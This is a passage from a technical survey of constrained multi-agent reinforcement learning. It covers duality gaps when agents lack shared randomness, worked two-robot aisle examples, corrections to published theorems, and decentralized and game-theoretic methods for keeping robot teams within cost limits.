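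Even with no duality gap, solving the penalized problem may not produce a feasible policy. At λ = 2/3, the hasty policy, the careful policy and the mixture all score 9, so an algorithm could return any of them. Lagrangian training may alternate between the hasty and careful policies forever. The average of its policies over many rounds can still be correct, and a single agent can turn that average into one policy.

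### What independent choices rule out

A team of independent agents often cannot do this. In the corridor, averaging the plans "A enters, B waits" and "B enters, A waits" gives each of these two pairs of actions a frequency of ½, which is the fair coin toss that no product policy can reproduce.

Chen and colleagues expressed this restriction as an extra condition on the occupation measure. For two agents, it is

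ρ(s, a¹, a²) · ρ(s) = ρ(s, a¹) · ρ(s, a²)

where leaving out an action means summing over it. For the averaged plans, the left side is ½ × 1 and the right side is ½ × ½. The condition is quadratic, and the set of measures that satisfy it is not convex. They know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this kind. Without the cost limits, or with a single agent, the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time. Larger networks do not help either, since no product of separate networks can imitate a shared coin.

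The duality gap of an independent team equals the extra reward that the team could earn within the limits if its agents shared a coin. Once the multipliers are fixed, the penalized problem has no limits, and a team without limits always has a deterministic optimal policy. Every deterministic policy is a product policy, so independent agents can score as high on the penalized problem as agents who share a coin. The lowest d(λ) is therefore the same for both. For agents who share a coin, it equals their best reward within the limits, because such a team is in effect a single agent.

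### Two robots and two aisles

To show that the gap can be positive, Chen and colleagues constructed a problem with one state, two agents and γ = ½. As an illustration, suppose that each robot chooses aisle 0 or aisle 1 at every step. Each job needs both robots, so the team earns 1 when they choose the same aisle and 0 otherwise. Each aisle also needs a minimum amount of service: the expected discounted number of joint visits to it must be at least 1/8. (As a cost limit, this means charging 1 for every step without a joint visit and setting the threshold at 15/8.)

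Let p and q be the robots' probabilities of choosing aisle 0. The discount weights add up to 2, so the problem is

maximize 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q), subject to 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8

For any fixed product pq, the reward is highest when p + q is smallest, which happens when p = q. The reward is then 2p² + 2(1 − p)², which rises as p moves away from ½ in either direction. The limits keep p between ¼ and ¾, so the reward is highest at those two values. At p = q = ¼, the team averages 1/8 of a joint visit to aisle 0 and 9/8 to aisle 1, for a reward of 5/4. At p = q = ¾, the visit counts swap and the reward is the same.

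With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ for the two aisles, the penalized score is

2pq(1 + λ₁) + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)(1 + λ₂) − (λ₁ + λ₂)/8

The Lagrangian is always largest at p = q = 1 or p = q = 0, depending on which multiplier is larger. This gives d(λ) = 2 + 2 max(λ₁, λ₂) − (λ₁ + λ₂)/8, which has its minimum of 2 at λ₁ = λ₂ = 0. The duality gap is 2 − 5/4 = 3/4. If the robots use a shared coin flip to decide where to go, they always meet and earn the full 2.

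Chen and colleagues analysed a primal-dual method that solves the penalized problem in each round and then adjusts the multipliers. In this example, it first sends both robots to aisle 0. Because aisle 1 has had no service, it then raises λ₂ and sends both robots there. In the next round, it sends them back to aisle 0. Every policy it produces is infeasible because one aisle is always left unserved.

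A single controller of both robots would produce the same sequence, although it has no duality gap, so the infeasible rounds alone are not evidence of a problem specific to teams. Unlike independent robots, however, the controller can then average the rounds into one policy that tosses a coin.

### How far training reduces the violation

For the general case, Chen and colleagues state a bound in their Theorem 2. The method runs for T rounds, keeps each multiplier below a cap Λₖ, and outputs one of the T policies at random. Its reward is at most a term of order 1/√T below that of the best product policy. The bound on violations is

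Σₖ Λₖ E[shortfall on constraint k] ≤ 22/(1 − γ) · √( K Σₖ Λₖ² / 2T ) + 2Δ

where K is the number of constraints and Δ is the duality gap. More training shrinks the first term but leaves 2Δ unchanged, so the method may settle on policies that break the limits.

However, the aisle example contradicts this bound as stated. With p = q = ½, each aisle gets ½ of a joint visit, which is 3/8 more than it needs, and the theorem's formula uses this margin to set both caps at 44/3. Every round's policy misses one aisle's minimum by 1/8, so the left side is 44/3 × 1/8 ≈ 1.83. The right side approaches 2Δ = 1.5 and falls below 1.83 after about 7.5 million rounds. The error is in the last part of the proof, which needs one fixed set of comparison multipliers for the whole run but chooses a new set each round, according to which constraints that round's policy breaks.

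The proof does work, without the gap term, for the shortfall of the scores averaged over the run. Independent agents do just as well as agents with a shared coin on each round's penalized problem, so the proof can use the best shared-coin policy as its benchmark instead of the product policy. The shortfall of the averages then shrinks to zero. In the aisle example, the rounds alternate, so the average reward is 2 and each aisle averages one joint visit.

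Taken together, the training rounds therefore give the shared-coin solution, but the robots need a shared coin to use it. If both robots draw the same round from the training log and follow its policy, they earn 2 and serve both aisles in expectation. If each robot draws its own round, they meet only half the time and earn 1 on average, less than the 5/4 that the best product policy earns.

### A theorem that claimed the opposite

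Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, presented a theorem that seems to rule out any such gap for teams whose agents see different parts of the state and remember their own observations and actions. They claimed that the gap is zero even though the agents randomize "without any common randomness". If this were true, Lagrangian training would have a sound basis for such teams, and they went on to design a Lagrangian method with a central trainer.

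Their proof uses a minimax theorem to swap the order of minimizing over policies and maximizing over multipliers. The theorem requires a convex set of policies and a penalized cost that is convex on that set. Averaging each agent's action probabilities separately gives a convex set, but the penalized cost is generally not convex because it contains products of the agents' probabilities, such as pq. Khan and Subramanian therefore let each agent draw a whole policy at random before the start. The cost is then linear in the joint distribution of these draws, but the set of independent draws is not convex. For example, averaging "both robots always choose aisle 0" and "both always choose aisle 1" makes the robots' choices depend on a shared coin flip, so their draws are no longer independent. The same step appears in a shorter paper, *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple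 Cooperative Agents* (2023).

The policies of Chen and colleagues depend only on the current state, not on memory of earlier steps, which complicates the comparison. In the aisle example, robots that can count steps need no coin. They can both choose aisle 0 at the first step and aisle 1 at every later step, which gives each aisle one discounted joint visit and earns the full reward of 2. The gap of 3/4 therefore depends on the robots being unable to tell one step from another.

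In a single-step version of the example, the robots choose only once, so memory is useless. Suppose each aisle needs a joint visit with probability at least 1/16. The best independent probabilities are again ¼ and ¼.

| What the robots can use | Best reward, original example | Best reward, one-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent choices, no memory | 5/4 | 5/8 |
| Independent choices and a step counter | 2 | 5/8 |
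| A shared coin | 2 | 1 |

The one-step version satisfies the assumptions of the 2023 theorem but has a gap of 3/8, so the theorem is false as stated. It becomes true if the agents can use a shared source of randomness.

The same researchers later made this correction in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (Khan and Subramanian, 2025), where they write that a zero gap in general requires joint randomization. They also prove that an agent gains nothing by privately drawing a policy at the start, because it can get the same results by randomizing as it goes. A joint draw can achieve more. With finitely many possible observations, it can match a coordinator who sees the information common to all the agents, randomizes, and tells each agent how to respond to its private information. In an August 2026 seminar talk, *Cooperative Multi-Agent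 Constrained POMDPs*, Subramanian (2026) presented the result that there is no gap when agents mix their policies jointly, along with a counterexample showing that a gap can exist when they mix independently.

The robots can share a coin without communicating during an episode. They could load the same list of random numbers before they set off and use the next number to choose among a few joint policies. This would be cheaper than installing a traffic light in the corridor, but the limits would hold only on average over the draws. In the aisle example, if one number determines the choice for a whole episode, one aisle gets no service in that episode. Drawing a new number at every step gives the same averages and spreads the service within each episode.

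### Learning without multipliers

A team without shared randomness has to search the product policies directly. Chen and colleagues proposed a way to do this based on CRPO, a single-agent method from 2021. At each iteration, the agents check the constraints in a random order. If they find one that misses its threshold by more than a tolerance η, they all take a step to improve it. Otherwise, they take a step to improve the reward. The method uses no multipliers, so its analysis does not depend on the duality gap.

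Each agent m updates its own policy:

new πᵐ(a | s) ∝ πᵐ(a | s) · exp( α Qᵐ(s, a) )

Here α is the step size and Qᵐ is the expected total of the chosen reward or safety score when agent m takes action a and the others follow their current policies. The agents communicate over a network and update at the same time, so each ignores the changes the others are making. The resulting error depends on the advantage gap ζ. This gap is the largest difference, over all states, actions and product policies, between the joint advantage and the sum of the agents' separate advantages.

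In the corridor game, the agents' separate advantages of moving add up to +2, but the joint advantage is −2, so the advantage gap is 4. The gap is zero only if the joint action value is a sum of separate functions, one per agent. Chen and colleagues proved that the method's reward shortfall and constraint violations shrink in proportion to 1/√T, down to error terms of order ζ/(1 − γ)².

This guarantee is useless in the aisle example because the robots would never take a step to improve a constraint. The safety scores have an advantage gap of 1, so the theorem sets η to at least 2 × 1/(½)² = 8, but no aisle can miss its minimum by more than 1/8. Chen and colleagues instead set η = −6α, which makes the robots aim slightly above each minimum. They proved that the policies become feasible and end up within 14α of the optimum at ¼ if p and q start within a factor of 1.5 of each other and pq starts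 between 0.06 and 0.135. In simulations from five such points with α = 0.001, the policies were feasible after 2,500 iterations.

The outcome depends on where training starts. A common starting point is the uniform policy, p = q = ½, where both aisles have enough service and neither robot can raise the reward by changing its own probability. The method therefore stays there, with a reward of 1.

The ranking of the two methods reverses in another example from the same paper. The team now earns 1 only when both robots choose aisle 0, and the expected discounted number of steps on which they choose the same aisle must be at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. The best policy without the constraint is p = q = 1, which earns 2. This policy also satisfies the constraint, so it remains the best policy and there is no duality gap. The primal-dual method finds it in one round, because with the multiplier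 at zero the method maximizes the reward alone.

The method without multipliers fails in this example if p + q = 1 at the start. Suppose robot A chooses aisle 0 with probability p = 0.7 and robot B with probability q = 0.3. To meet more often, A moves towards aisle 1 and B moves towards aisle 0 by the same amount. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so the expected number of meetings, 4p(1 − p), never exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in simulations from five starting points. However, a small change that breaks the symmetry lets the robots settle on one aisle. Taking turns would also break the symmetry if they started at 0.7 and 0.3, although they might settle on the wrong aisle first. It would not help if both started at ½.

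### What follows for MAPPO-Lagrangian

Chen and colleagues list the method in Gu and colleagues' 2021 paper among the primal-dual methods whose convergence had not been proven. A duality gap can arise under Gu and colleagues' problem definition, even though each agent's cost depends only on the state and its own action. In the one-step example, the next state can record which aisles the robots chose. Robot A then incurs a cost of 1 in that state unless both chose aisle 0, and robot B incurs a cost of 1 unless both chose aisle 1. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues found a similar gap in constrained potential games, where agents have their own rewards.

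The analysis of the primal-dual method does not directly apply to MAPPO-Lagrangian. The primal-dual method jumps between the two aisles because it solves each penalized problem almost completely before changing the multipliers. MAPPO-Lagrangian takes only a few clipped gradient steps per turn, so it changes its policies gradually and may pass through feasible ones on the way.

Even with small steps, the best product policy would not be stable. In the original aisle example, the multipliers that fit p = q = ¼ are λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0. Each robot then values the two aisles equally, at ¼ × 3 for aisle 0 and ¾ × 1 for aisle 1. But if both probabilities rise slightly above ¼, aisle 0 becomes the better choice for both robots, and their next steps move them further from ¼. A calculation for small gradient steps shows that this drift occurs however quickly the multipliers respond. If λ₁ and λ₂ stay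 fixed at 0.78, the "Lagrangian coefficient" in the published settings, the penalty favours neither aisle. The robots then drift towards whichever aisle they already prefer and stop serving the other.

Enforcing the constraint inside each update works better in this example. With q = ¼, robot A could raise the reward by lowering p, but aisle 0 would then get too little service. An exact update that includes the limit therefore keeps p at ¼, and the same reasoning holds for B. This supports the idea behind MACPO, although its practical updates are not exact.

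A duality gap arises only when the best policy within the limits needs correlated choices, so these examples don't show that MAPPO-Lagrangian must break limits on other tasks. If a deterministic policy is best even among policies with a shared coin, the gap is zero. The examples also don't show how large the gap is for robots walking down a corridor, where the agents can use the changing state they see to coordinate their actions. The low costs that Gu and colleagues measured remain valid evidence for those tasks.

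Researchers are still developing Lagrangian methods for teams. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson divide the joint problem into pairwise regions, each with shared action-value functions for the main objective and for the constraints. A zero duality gap for joint policies is enough to justify any such method only if the agents can also randomize jointly when they act.

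## Cooperative teams without a central trainer or agreed turns (2021 to 2024)

A shared coin can help robots act together, but the guarantees for teams also depend on help during training. In MACPO, a central trainer fits value networks to information from all the agents, sets the order in which they update, and sends each agent the changes made by those before it in the same round. A team with a common goal but no trainer must replace each of these functions or do without it.

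### Taking turns without a trainer

The order of turns is easy to replace with a list that the robots load before they start. They also don't need reports of each other's changes if they collect new data before every turn. While robot B learns, robot A's policy stays fixed, so A is part of B's environment, and B's data already reflect A's latest update. If B sees the full state and the shared reward and calculates exactly, the single-agent TRPO bound applies to its update, so the team's return cannot fall.

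Collecting a new batch for each agent requires more data. In the walking experiments of Gu and colleagues, every agent used the same batch of 16,000 steps for its turn. If each of ten agents needed a new batch, they would have to collect 160,000 steps per round.

To protect A's cost limit, B also needs A's cost signal and threshold. If every robot receives every cost signal and threshold, B can apply CPO's full cost bound to each cost on its turn, and all the limits hold. The robots do not have to share their policies.

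### What simultaneous updates cost

In many decentralized methods, all the agents update at once, so each agent learns from data collected with teammates whose policies have since changed. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, looked for a guarantee that still holds under these conditions. They studied IPPO and MAPPO, in which each agent uses the probability ratio of its own policy and ignores changes in the other agents' policies.

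Their proof switches the agents from old to new policies one at a time and adds up the effects on the probabilities of an agent's next local state. Let N be the number of agents, ξ a bound on the size of any advantage, and α the sum of the agents' average total variation distances. Their Theorem 3.7 is

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · [ U₁ + … + U_N − 2Nγξα/(1 − γ) ]

where Uⱼ is the average advantage that agent j gains by changing its policy. J is the expected return from one agent's local starting state, and the bound holds for every agent.

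To keep α below a chosen δ, Sun and colleagues limit each agent's distance to δ/N, where N is the number of agents. They prove that an agent's distance is at most ε if all its probability ratios stay between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. The clipping range should therefore be inversely proportional to the number of agents.

The rule is sensible, but the theorem does not justify it at ordinary discount factors. An agent that moves by a total variation distance αⱼ can gain at most 2ξαⱼ, so the U terms add up to at most 2ξα. The penalty is Nγ/(1 − γ) times that maximum. The bound can therefore be positive only if γ is below 1/3 for two agents, or below 1/11 for ten. TRPO's penalty shrinks with the square of the step, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the step is small enough. Here, the possible gain and the penalty both shrink in proportion to the step, so at ordinary discount factors an agent that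 maximized the bound would never change its policy.

Each Uⱼ also depends on the new policies of the agents before j, and agents that update simultaneously cannot know those policies. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that practical algorithms have to use a biased estimate instead.

A more useful bound, which is not theirs, follows from the TRPO bound for the whole team. The TRPO bound applies whether the agents update together or in turn, but it requires the joint advantage averaged over all the agents' new policies. The sum of the agents' separate advantages, each calculated with the teammates' old policies, omits only the interactions between two or more agents' policy changes. This error shrinks with the square of the step size. Small enough simultaneous steps therefore raise the team's return if the separate advantages are exact and not all zero.

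For example, suppose γ = 0.99 and each agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. The better action has an advantage of 1/N, the worse one has an advantage of −1/N, and all joint advantages lie between −1 and 1. If every agent raises the probability of its better action by x, the surrogate increases by 200x. The TRPO penalty is about 39,600 × 2Nx², and interactions between agents could subtract up to about 200N(N − 1)x² more. The table compares this bound with Theorem 3.7 when the agents move by a total of 0.1.

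| | 2 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed shift per agent under the δ/N rule, with δ = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Theorem 3.7: largest possible gain from that shift | 20 | 20 |
| Theorem 3.7: penalty for that shift | 3,960 | 19,800 |
| Quadratic bound: best shift per agent | 0.00063 | 0.00012 |
| Quadratic bound: guaranteed gain from the best shift | 0.063 | 0.012 |
| Share of the quadratic penalty due to interactions | 0.25% | 2.2% |

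With five times as many agents, the best shift per agent is about a fifth as large, which agrees with the δ/N rule. Most of the penalty comes from changes in the states the team visits, and taking turns would not remove that part. Taking turns matters more when steps are large, as in the corridor game.

The slack in a shared cost limit must be divided in a similar way, so that the agents do not all use the same slack. If the slack is 0.01, an equal split would let each of two agents add 0.005 to the cost, or each of ten agents 0.001, minus an allowance for interactions. This works only for costs that every agent can measure. If B cannot measure A's cost, smaller steps only delay the violation.

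Sun and colleagues tested clipping on StarCraft II battles. With a fixed clipping range, the total distance the team's policies moved grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. A range of 0.1 gave the best returns on the four maps they compared, while ranges of 0.5 and 1.0 made returns plateau early, especially with 10 or 27 agents. For teams that large, they recommend even smaller ranges, such as 0.03 to 0.08. With a range of 0.01, the policies of teams of five and eight barely improved.

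Clipping did not strictly enforce these ranges, and some ratios still exceeded 1.2 with a range of 0.1. Clipping the joint ratio of the whole team also worked better than clipping each agent's ratio, even with 27 agents, so an equal split may not be the best way to divide the allowance. The experiments did not use agreed turns, but they still needed a central trainer because the algorithms trained networks that all the agents shared. Still, a robot could apply the δ/N rule by itself if it knew the number of teammates.

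### Sharing parameters with neighbours

B can learn about A's cost through communication, but not through smaller steps. *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Safe Dec-PG for agents that communicate only with their neighbours in a network. Each agent keeps its own reward and costs private, though these may depend on everyone's actions. The team maximizes the average of the agents' rewards. There is no central critic, but every agent observes the full state and all the actions.

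Each agent i keeps a copy, θᵢ, of the policy parameters of the whole team. In every round, it averages its copy with those of its neighbours and takes a gradient step:

θᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ θⱼ − β gᵢ

The weights Wᵢⱼ add up to one and are zero for agents with no direct link to i. The step size is β, and gᵢ is agent i's estimate of the gradient of the whole team's loss, which combines negative reward with penalties for breaking the limits. Each agent also averages its estimate with its neighbours' estimates, then adds the latest change in its own gradient. Finally, each agent adjusts its own Lagrange multiplier.

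Suppose B's only parameter is its probability of stopping in the corridor. A's copy of this parameter is 0.1 and B's is 0.3, so averaging them with equal weights sets both to 0.2. A can calculate that its own expected cost rises by 0.9 for each unit increase in this probability. Once A's multiplier is positive, that gradient spreads through the network and pushes B to stop less often. Safe Dec-PG therefore includes the direct effect of one agent's policy on another's cost, which Lemma 4.3 omits.

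*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) criticizes decentralization through parameter sharing for assuming that agents are homogeneous and that their policies converge to a consensus. In Safe Dec-PG as Lu and colleagues define it, however, the agents only have to agree on the full list of parameters, which can contain a different policy for each agent. Every agent must also store the whole list, which is the heavier requirement.

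### What convergence promises about safety

Lu and colleagues proved that Safe Dec-PG approaches a first-order stationary point, where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, the multipliers have settled, and all the copies agree. They measure the distance from such a point by an optimality gap. If the agents sample enough episodes of sufficient length, the expected square of the gap at a round picked at random from T rounds is at most of order log(T)/√T. Under this bound, halving the gap takes roughly 16 times as many rounds.

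This does not guarantee anything about a particular round. The multipliers start at zero, so the first policy change ignores the limits. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the team could break its limits badly in the first 100 and still have a small average gap. The theorem does not guarantee that a feasible team stays feasible, or that reward rises from one round to the next. Gu and colleagues wanted a guarantee that included both.

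A stationary point can still exceed a limit because the theorem caps the multipliers. A multiplier at its cap cannot rise further, so it counts as stationary even if the cost is still too high. If every multiplier is below its cap, an exact stationary point satisfies the limits but may not be the best policy. The uniform policy in the aisle example is one such point.

In the main experiment, five agents moved towards their own landmarks and tried not to collide. Safe Dec-PG did much better on the safety measure than a decentralized method without constraints, and earned a similar task reward. Both methods' rewards already penalized collisions, so the difference came from the added constraint. The agents estimated their gradients from only 20 steps per episode, so this was a small test of long-term safety.

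*DePAint* (2023) is another decentralized algorithm, designed for limits on peak costs as well as average ones.

### Policies that look only κ links away

It is hard to give every robot in a team of hundreds all the states, actions and parameters. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses κ-hop policies, in which each agent uses only the states of agents within κ steps of it in a graph of the team. With κ = 1, an agent uses the states of its direct neighbours, and with κ = 2 it also uses those of their neighbours. The agent's value estimates also leave out the states and actions of agents more than κ steps away.

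All the agents update at the same time. Each one estimates how its action affects the rewards and costs of the agents within κ links of it in the graph, and weights each cost by a multiplier sent by the agent whose cost it is. B therefore takes account of A's cost only if A is within that radius.

The method relies on influence fading with distance. Let Mᵢⱼ be the largest effect that agent j's state and action can have on the probabilities of agent i's next local state, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. Ying and colleagues assume that for every agent i,

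Σⱼ e^(ω·d(i, j)) Mᵢⱼ ≤ χ, with χ < 2/γ

where d(i, j) is the number of links between the agents and ω > 0 sets how fast influence fades. The error from truncating the gradient is then at most proportional to e^(−ωκ). With ω = 0.7, each additional link roughly halves the bound on the error.

This condition is severe for robots that move around. The sum includes each robot's influence on itself. A robot cannot reach the same place in one step from two distant positions, so Mᵢᵢ takes its largest possible value, 2. With γ = 0.99, the whole sum must stay below about 2.02. This leaves about 0.02 for all the other robots, which together may change the probability of any outcome for this robot by only about one percentage point. But a robot that stops in a narrow corridor can determine whether the robot behind it moves at all. The corridor therefore violates the assumption at this discount factor,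 whatever the value of κ. Truncation might still work there, but the theorem does not apply.

When the assumption does hold and the agents calculate exactly, at least one round in a run of T comes close to a stationary point. The squared gap in that round is at most of order T^(−2/3) plus an error of order e^(−2ωκ). More training does not remove the second term. As with Safe Dec-PG, the guarantee does not limit constraint violations during training.

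Ying and colleagues tested their method on a game in which 20 pistons move a ball together. A radius of 1 performed about as well as a radius of 3, although the larger radius needed fewer iterations. The constraint set a minimum on how much each piston's states varied, so the result is evidence about truncation more than physical safety. On two problems with ordinary cumulative rewards and constraints, the method also beat centralized and decentralized versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

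Researchers are still studying the conditions under which local information is enough. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) studies locality for methods in which agents pass messages within a radius κ.

### Local information with agreed turns

Zhang and colleagues combined κ-hop policies with trust-region updates in Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian (Scal-MAPPO-L). Each agent estimates its advantages from the states and actions of agents within κ links, so the method doesn't need a critic that observes the whole system. Two assumptions about how influence fades with distance let them bound the information lost by ignoring agents farther away. Under their theorem, reward improves and the safety constraints hold, but the agents must still update one after another.

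Truncation weakens the guarantee from such a bound. Suppose each advantage estimate may be wrong by up to 0.1. An agent that moves a probability x from one action to another can then misjudge the resulting gain by up to 0.2x. If the estimated advantages are +1 and −1, the apparent gain is 2x, so the change is still an improvement to first order. But if they are +0.05 and −0.05, the apparent gain is only 0.1x, and the change could make performance worse. Smaller steps do not help, because the gain and the error shrink together. For a cost, the agent has to reserve some of the slack in its constraint to cover the error.

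A larger radius κ would not by itself fix Lemma 4.3, because a surrogate based only on A's own actions omits B's effect on A's cost for every κ, even if A observes B. A κ-hop bound needs separate terms to account for the first-order effects of other agents. On B's turn, those terms would have to cover B's effect on the costs of all agents within κ links, with an allowance for agents farther away. The terms are still needed when agents take turns, because taking turns does not give B a measure of A's cost.

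Zhang and colleagues tested Scal-MAPPO-L on an Ant, a ManyAgent Ant and a pair of coupled HalfCheetahs. They found that its performance improved considerably once κ reached 3, approaching that of MAPPO-Lagrangian and exceeding it in some environments.

The Ant result is weak evidence for local learning in large teams. The 4x2 task has only four agents, and two agents in a connected group of four can be at most three links apart. If the links join agents, a radius of 3 therefore covers the whole team. The agents also share the Ant's safety costs, so the experiment doesn't test the case where one agent causes a cost that another incurs.

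### Agreeing on the price of a shared limit

Recent work has the agents agree on multipliers instead of policy parameters. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, from May 2026, covers agents that do not affect each other's movements but share a limited resource. For example, ten robots in separate rooms might draw power from one supply. If the supply can provide 10 units and each robot draws 2, the team exceeds the limit by 10 units, but no robot can detect this from its own consumption. In the paper's experiments, independent learners failed to find feasible solutions because they could not determine how much each should contribute to meeting the limit.

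In the proposed method, neighbouring robots exchange and average their Lagrange multipliers until the multipliers are approximately equal. The common multiplier acts as a penalty on power use. It rises while the team uses too much, and each robot then decides how much power it still needs. A robot with urgent work can draw more than one that can wait, which a fixed allowance of 1 unit each would prevent.

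This setting avoids much of the difficulty with simultaneous updates. When the robots move independently, the total expected consumption is the sum of their separate amounts, so changing their policies at the same time has the same effect on the total as adding up the effects of each change alone. B also does not need to learn how its movements affect A's costs, as it would in the corridor.

The method also gives each policy the current multipliers as an input, which is the "state augmentation" in the title. The robots can therefore respond to changes in the multipliers while they work. A common multiplier might serve as the signal that was missing in the aisle example, because if both robots see that aisle 1 has become more valuable, they can switch to it together. But a multiplier based on measured consumption rises only after the team has used too much, so it cannot keep the team within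 its limit at every update.

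## Learners with aims of their own (2023 to 2024)

Ten robots that share a power supply may belong to different companies, each paid only for its own deliveries. The robots must still keep their total consumption within the limit, but a change that benefits one company may no longer benefit the others.

The safety half of the 2021 guarantee still holds when agents have separate rewards, provided its cost bound is repaired. In the repaired procedure, each agent keeps every agent's cost bound within its threshold, and the argument for safety doesn't depend on the reward. If robots with different employers all followed the procedure, their costs would stay within the limits. The guarantee about reward fails, however, which removes much of a robot's reason to follow the procedure.

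### When one robot's gain is another's loss

The reward proof of Kuba and colleagues covers a single return, so with separate rewards an update that raises B's return may lower A's.

Suppose robot A earns 1 when both robots are in the same aisle, because it needs help with lifting, while B earns 1 when it has an aisle to itself. Both start in aisle 0. B moves to aisle 1, which raises its reward by 1 and lowers A's by 1. A follows, B moves back to aisle 0, and A follows again. The robots are now back where they began after four updates, each of which raised the moving robot's reward by 1. No quantity that depends only on their positions can rise at every update, because it would have to end higher than it started even though the positions are the same.

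The robots could agree to accept only updates that lower neither robot's return. Returns would then never fall, but in this game neither robot could ever move.

### A learner outside the procedure

A robot with its own employer may also ignore the limit δ on how far a policy may move in one update. Chen and colleagues give a bound, as a step in a convergence proof, that shows how much this could matter. Let d be the largest change in the joint policy in any state, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities (the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation). If every step costs between 0 and 1, the expected discounted cost changes by at most

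d / (1 − γ)²

This is because differences accumulate. After i steps, the probabilities of the states differ by at most i × d in total, and the choice of action adds another d. Multiplying (i + 1)d by γⁱ and summing over all steps gives the formula. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.02, the bound is 2, and the highest possible cost is 10.

The formula is only an upper bound. Because costs lie between 0 and 1, half of it is also a valid bound, and the true change can come close to that half. Suppose B has never left a pallet in the corridor and now does so with probability 0.01 at each step. This is a shift of 0.02, because one action's probability rises by 0.01 and another's falls by 0.01. If an abandoned pallet gives A a cost of 1 at every later step, A's expected cost rises from 0 to about 0.83. With γ = 0.99, it would rise to about 50 out of a possible 100.

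If A's limit is 0.5, A met it before B's update and breaks it afterwards, although A's own policy is the same.

A could keep some slack in reserve. By the formula, a slack of 0.1 at γ = 0.9 covers any shift of up to 0.001, but A would need to know that B's shift will be that small, and to restore the slack before every further shift. MACPO's fixed δ does not keep shifts that small. In the walking experiments δ is 0.0065, and a robot that kept its KL divergence below that value in every state could still shift by up to 0.114. The bound for that shift is above the maximum cost of 10. A robot that ignores δ could replace its policy altogether.

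### Constrained Nash equilibria

When no single return can serve as the goal, researchers usually look for a joint policy that no agent wants to leave. Let Vᵢ(π) be agent i's own expected total reward, and let π₋ᵢ stand for the other agents' policies. A joint policy π is a constrained ε-Nash equilibrium if it is feasible and

Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(π) + ε

for every agent i and every policy π′ᵢ that keeps the team feasible. With ε = 0, it is a constrained Nash equilibrium.

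This definition considers only deviations that respect the limits. A robot willing to break them may gain a lot by leaving the equilibrium, so the equilibrium does not protect anyone from the outsider in the corridor. An equilibrium can also be unfair. If two robots share 10 units of power and each earns more by using more, then every way of dividing the 10 units is an equilibrium, even A taking all 10 and B taking none, because neither can draw more without breaking the limit.

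Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* that an equilibrium may not exist when each agent has its own limits. Gérard Debreu proved existence for such games in 1952, but he assumed that every player has an allowed reply whatever the others do. Robot A has no allowed reply when B blocks the corridor and nothing A does can lower its cost. When rewards differ, the separate thresholds of Gu and colleagues are therefore a harder case than shared limits, which most of the results below assume.

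### Potential games

In some games with separate rewards, one quantity still rises whenever an agent improves its own return. These are potential games. They have a function Φ of the joint policy, called the potential, such that for any change by one agent alone,

Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) = Φ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π)

A constrained Markov potential game adds cost limits that depend on the joint policy. If all the agents have the same reward, Φ is their common return. The two-aisle chase has no potential, because Φ would have to rise by 1 four times and end at its starting value.

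In a one-step example with separate rewards, two warehouse robots, A and B, each keep their own delivery fees and pay the same congestion charge. The potential Φ is the sum of their fees minus one congestion charge. Suppose A finds a route that earns it 3 more in fees and raises the charge by 2. A's reward and Φ both rise by 1, but B, which did nothing, loses 2, so the robots' total reward falls by 1. A rise in Φ therefore does not show whether the robots are better off as a group.

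Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues introduced the constrained version in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. They proved that any feasible policy with the highest potential Φ is a constrained Nash equilibrium, because any gain an agent could make within the limits would raise the potential further. But the agents usually do not know Φ, and searching all feasible joint policies soon becomes intractable as the number of agents grows.

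### One change at a time

Alatur and colleagues instead let the agents climb the potential without knowing it. Their method, CA-CMPG (coordinate ascent for constrained Markov potential games), starts from a feasible joint policy and repeats three steps:

1. Each agent in turn finds a nearly best policy for itself that keeps all the costs within their limits, while the others keep their policies fixed. This is a single-agent constrained problem.
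2. The agents compare how much each of them would gain.
3. Only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy. If no gain exceeds ε/2, the procedure stops.

Adopting only one policy change per iteration keeps the robots from using up the same slack in the limits, because the new policy meets those limits given the policies that the other robots will actually follow.

Each change raises the potential by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most nH in total. The procedure therefore stops within 2nH/ε iterations at a constrained ε-Nash equilibrium. Two robots with six-step episodes and ε = 0.1 need at most 240 iterations, and every joint policy along the way is feasible.

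The single-agent solutions must keep the cost at or below the limit. If they may exceed it even slightly, the procedure can get stuck at an infeasible policy. The agents also need a feasible policy to start from. With one shared cost, they can find one by ignoring reward and minimizing the cost, since some deterministic policy achieves the minimum and the agents can follow it without shared randomness. With several coupled limits, the search may be much harder. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a 1986 result that finding a feasible point is NP-hard even when the constraints are well behaved in each player's own strategy.

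### How many samples the turns need

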